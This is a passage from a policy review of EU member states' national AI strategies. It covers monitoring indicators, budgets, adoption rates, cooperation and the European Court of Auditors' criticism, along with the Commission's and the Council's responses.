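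Some governments do follow their own progress closely. Austria had completed 55 of the 65 measures it monitors, and Malta tracks 72 action points. The Austrian figure answers part of the question from 2021, because it indicates that a government is doing most of what it promised, but it doesn't show whether the measures helped anyone. A ministry can count an advice centre as completed once it opens, even if few companies visit. Spain's system is more ambitious, because the government reviews impact indicators for individual projects every quarter and reports to its Council of Ministers once a year.

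The OECD's second volume looks at who uses AI. In 2024, adoption was 8 per cent in transport and 11 per cent in manufacturing, compared with 13 per cent in the EU economy as a whole. There were no comparable figures for healthcare or agriculture, though the OECD thinks uptake was limited there too. Many organisations used AI only for narrow tasks such as text mining, or were still running pilots. The main obstacles were a lack of skilled staff, poor or fragmented data, high initial costs, weak internet connections in rural areas, and complex rules.

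These figures are useful for choosing policies, but they can't show what the strategies achieved. Companies would have adopted some AI without any strategy, and adoption has very likely risen since 2024 for reasons that have little to do with governments. To estimate the effect of a voucher or training scheme, evaluators would need to compare companies that received it with similar ones that did not. This comparison would be a good use of the evaluations governments say they are already doing, provided they publish them.

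### Gaps that later reviewers added

The 2021 edition did not single out missing indicators as a gap. A year later, Jorge Ricart and colleagues found that all countries considered it important to evaluate their progress, but only Finland, France and Hungary had a list of key performance indicators for measuring it. By the end of 2024, the OECD had identified eight countries that were tracking such indicators or planning to: Austria, Czechia, Estonia, France, Malta, Romania, Slovenia and Spain.

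France is the only country on both lists. Finland now reviews its AI policies as part of its digital strategy, without dedicated indicators. The OECD's table shows no monitoring arrangements for Hungary. So more governments use indicators than in 2022, but a government can easily drop them when it replaces a strategy, after which nobody can compare results over time.

Other countries, including Croatia and the Netherlands, rely on the indicators of the Digital Decade, the EU's programme of digital targets for 2030. These indicators are comparable across countries, but the main one for AI is the share of businesses that use it, which is of little help in judging a policy for schools or hospitals. The OECD recommends common EU indicators for AI. The Commission and the Member States had planned to agree on such indicators in 2019.

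Budgets are another gap. Only 12 of the 27 Member States had a dedicated budget for their AI strategy. The others pay for AI through individual ministries or general digital programmes. The figures in the 2022 edition's investment chapter are no easier to add up than those of 2021. France planned EUR 2.22 billion over five years, including private money. The Czech strategy had no definite estimate. Norway's figure combined AI with robotics and big data. The chapter gives EUR 2.46 million for the digital part of Portugal's recovery plan, but the five components it lists add up to EUR 2.46 billion and cover schools and public administration as well as AI.

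Later reviewers also looked at whether countries were working together, one of the main reasons for the Coordinated Plan. Of the 27 governments, 21 told the OECD that they had considered the plan in at least some parts of their strategies. Many found its goals valuable but wanted more practical guidance on reaching them. The OECD concludes that, in practice, domestic priorities determine most of the strategies' content and there is little structured cooperation across borders. The exceptions are mostly areas in which the EU had already organised joint projects, such as cloud computing, supercomputers and genomic data. More than half of the Member States have large AI research centres, but few of the centres belong to national networks or work with centres abroad.

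The last addition is the environmental cost of AI itself. The cross-country chapter of 2021 describes AI as a tool for protecting the environment and supercomputers as a resource countries should have more of. By 2024, only seven Member States reported measures to reduce AI's footprint, such as making models and data centres more energy-efficient, while over two-thirds were expanding their supercomputing capacity.

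### The "right track" and the auditors' criticism

Jorge Ricart and colleagues concluded in 2022 that the EU and its Member States were "on the right track" to seize the benefits of AI and promote trustworthy AI. They had some grounds for this, since three more countries had adopted a strategy and documents written after the 2021 review were more alike in their goals and structure. This is evidence that governments were planning the kinds of things they had agreed on, but only weak evidence that they would carry them out.

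In 2022, 21 countries had a national data strategy or planned one, but the OECD counted only 15 Member States with one at the end of 2024. The definitions may differ, and the 2022 count also covered Norway and Switzerland. Still, some of the plans had probably been dropped or delayed.

The European Court of Auditors was much more critical. It considered the 2018 and 2021 plans comprehensive and broadly in line with international best practice, but found that the Commission's coordination with the Member States had only "limited effects" because the Commission lacked the necessary powers and information. There was no proper system for monitoring how AI investments performed, and it was unclear what each country would contribute to the EU's investment target, which had not changed since 2018. According to eucrim's summary, *European Court of Auditors' Special Report on EU Efforts for a Robust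 AI Ecosystem*, the auditors recommended that the Commission reassess this target, coordinate better with governments and label AI spending consistently across the EU budget.

The two verdicts are partly about different things. The JRC compared national documents with agreed goals, while the auditors examined the Commission's work. Where they overlap, the auditors are more convincing, because the JRC is part of the Commission and was assessing progress on the Commission's own plan, mostly without data on results. The audit doesn't show that the national strategies failed, though. It reports that the gap in AI investment between the EU and the United States more than doubled between 2018 and 2020, to over EUR 10 billion, but many Member States had no strategy for most of that period, and the others had only just begun.

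In its reply, the European Commission (2024) argued that the 2018 plan had clearly succeeded because 23 countries had adopted strategies, even if some were late. It also noted that the EU had allocated over EUR 3 billion to AI research and development in 2021–2022, more than the EUR 1 billion a year it had planned. The second point is stronger because adopting a strategy is only a step towards the plan's aims.

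On monitoring, the Commission noted that AI Watch had followed the adoption of strategies from the beginning. But it came close to conceding the point when it announced that it had started work with the OECD in 2023 on a new system to track implementation, investment and uptake. The OECD's two volumes came out of this cooperation and continue the comparisons that AI Watch began.

The Member States' ministers responded in the Council of the European Union's *Council conclusions on the Special Report No. 08/2024* (2024), adopted on 5 November. The Council agreed that measurable targets and indicators were needed to help turn research results into products, but said these should not create extra burdens for funding recipients, Member States or the bodies that run the programmes.

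This is a reasonable concern, given how many questionnaires governments already fill in. Labelling AI projects when they receive funding would be one way to get better data without more surveys. The Commission told the auditors that it already does this for Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. But in November 2025 the OECD found that a lack of such labels made it hard to track EU money for national AI activities and to compare countries.
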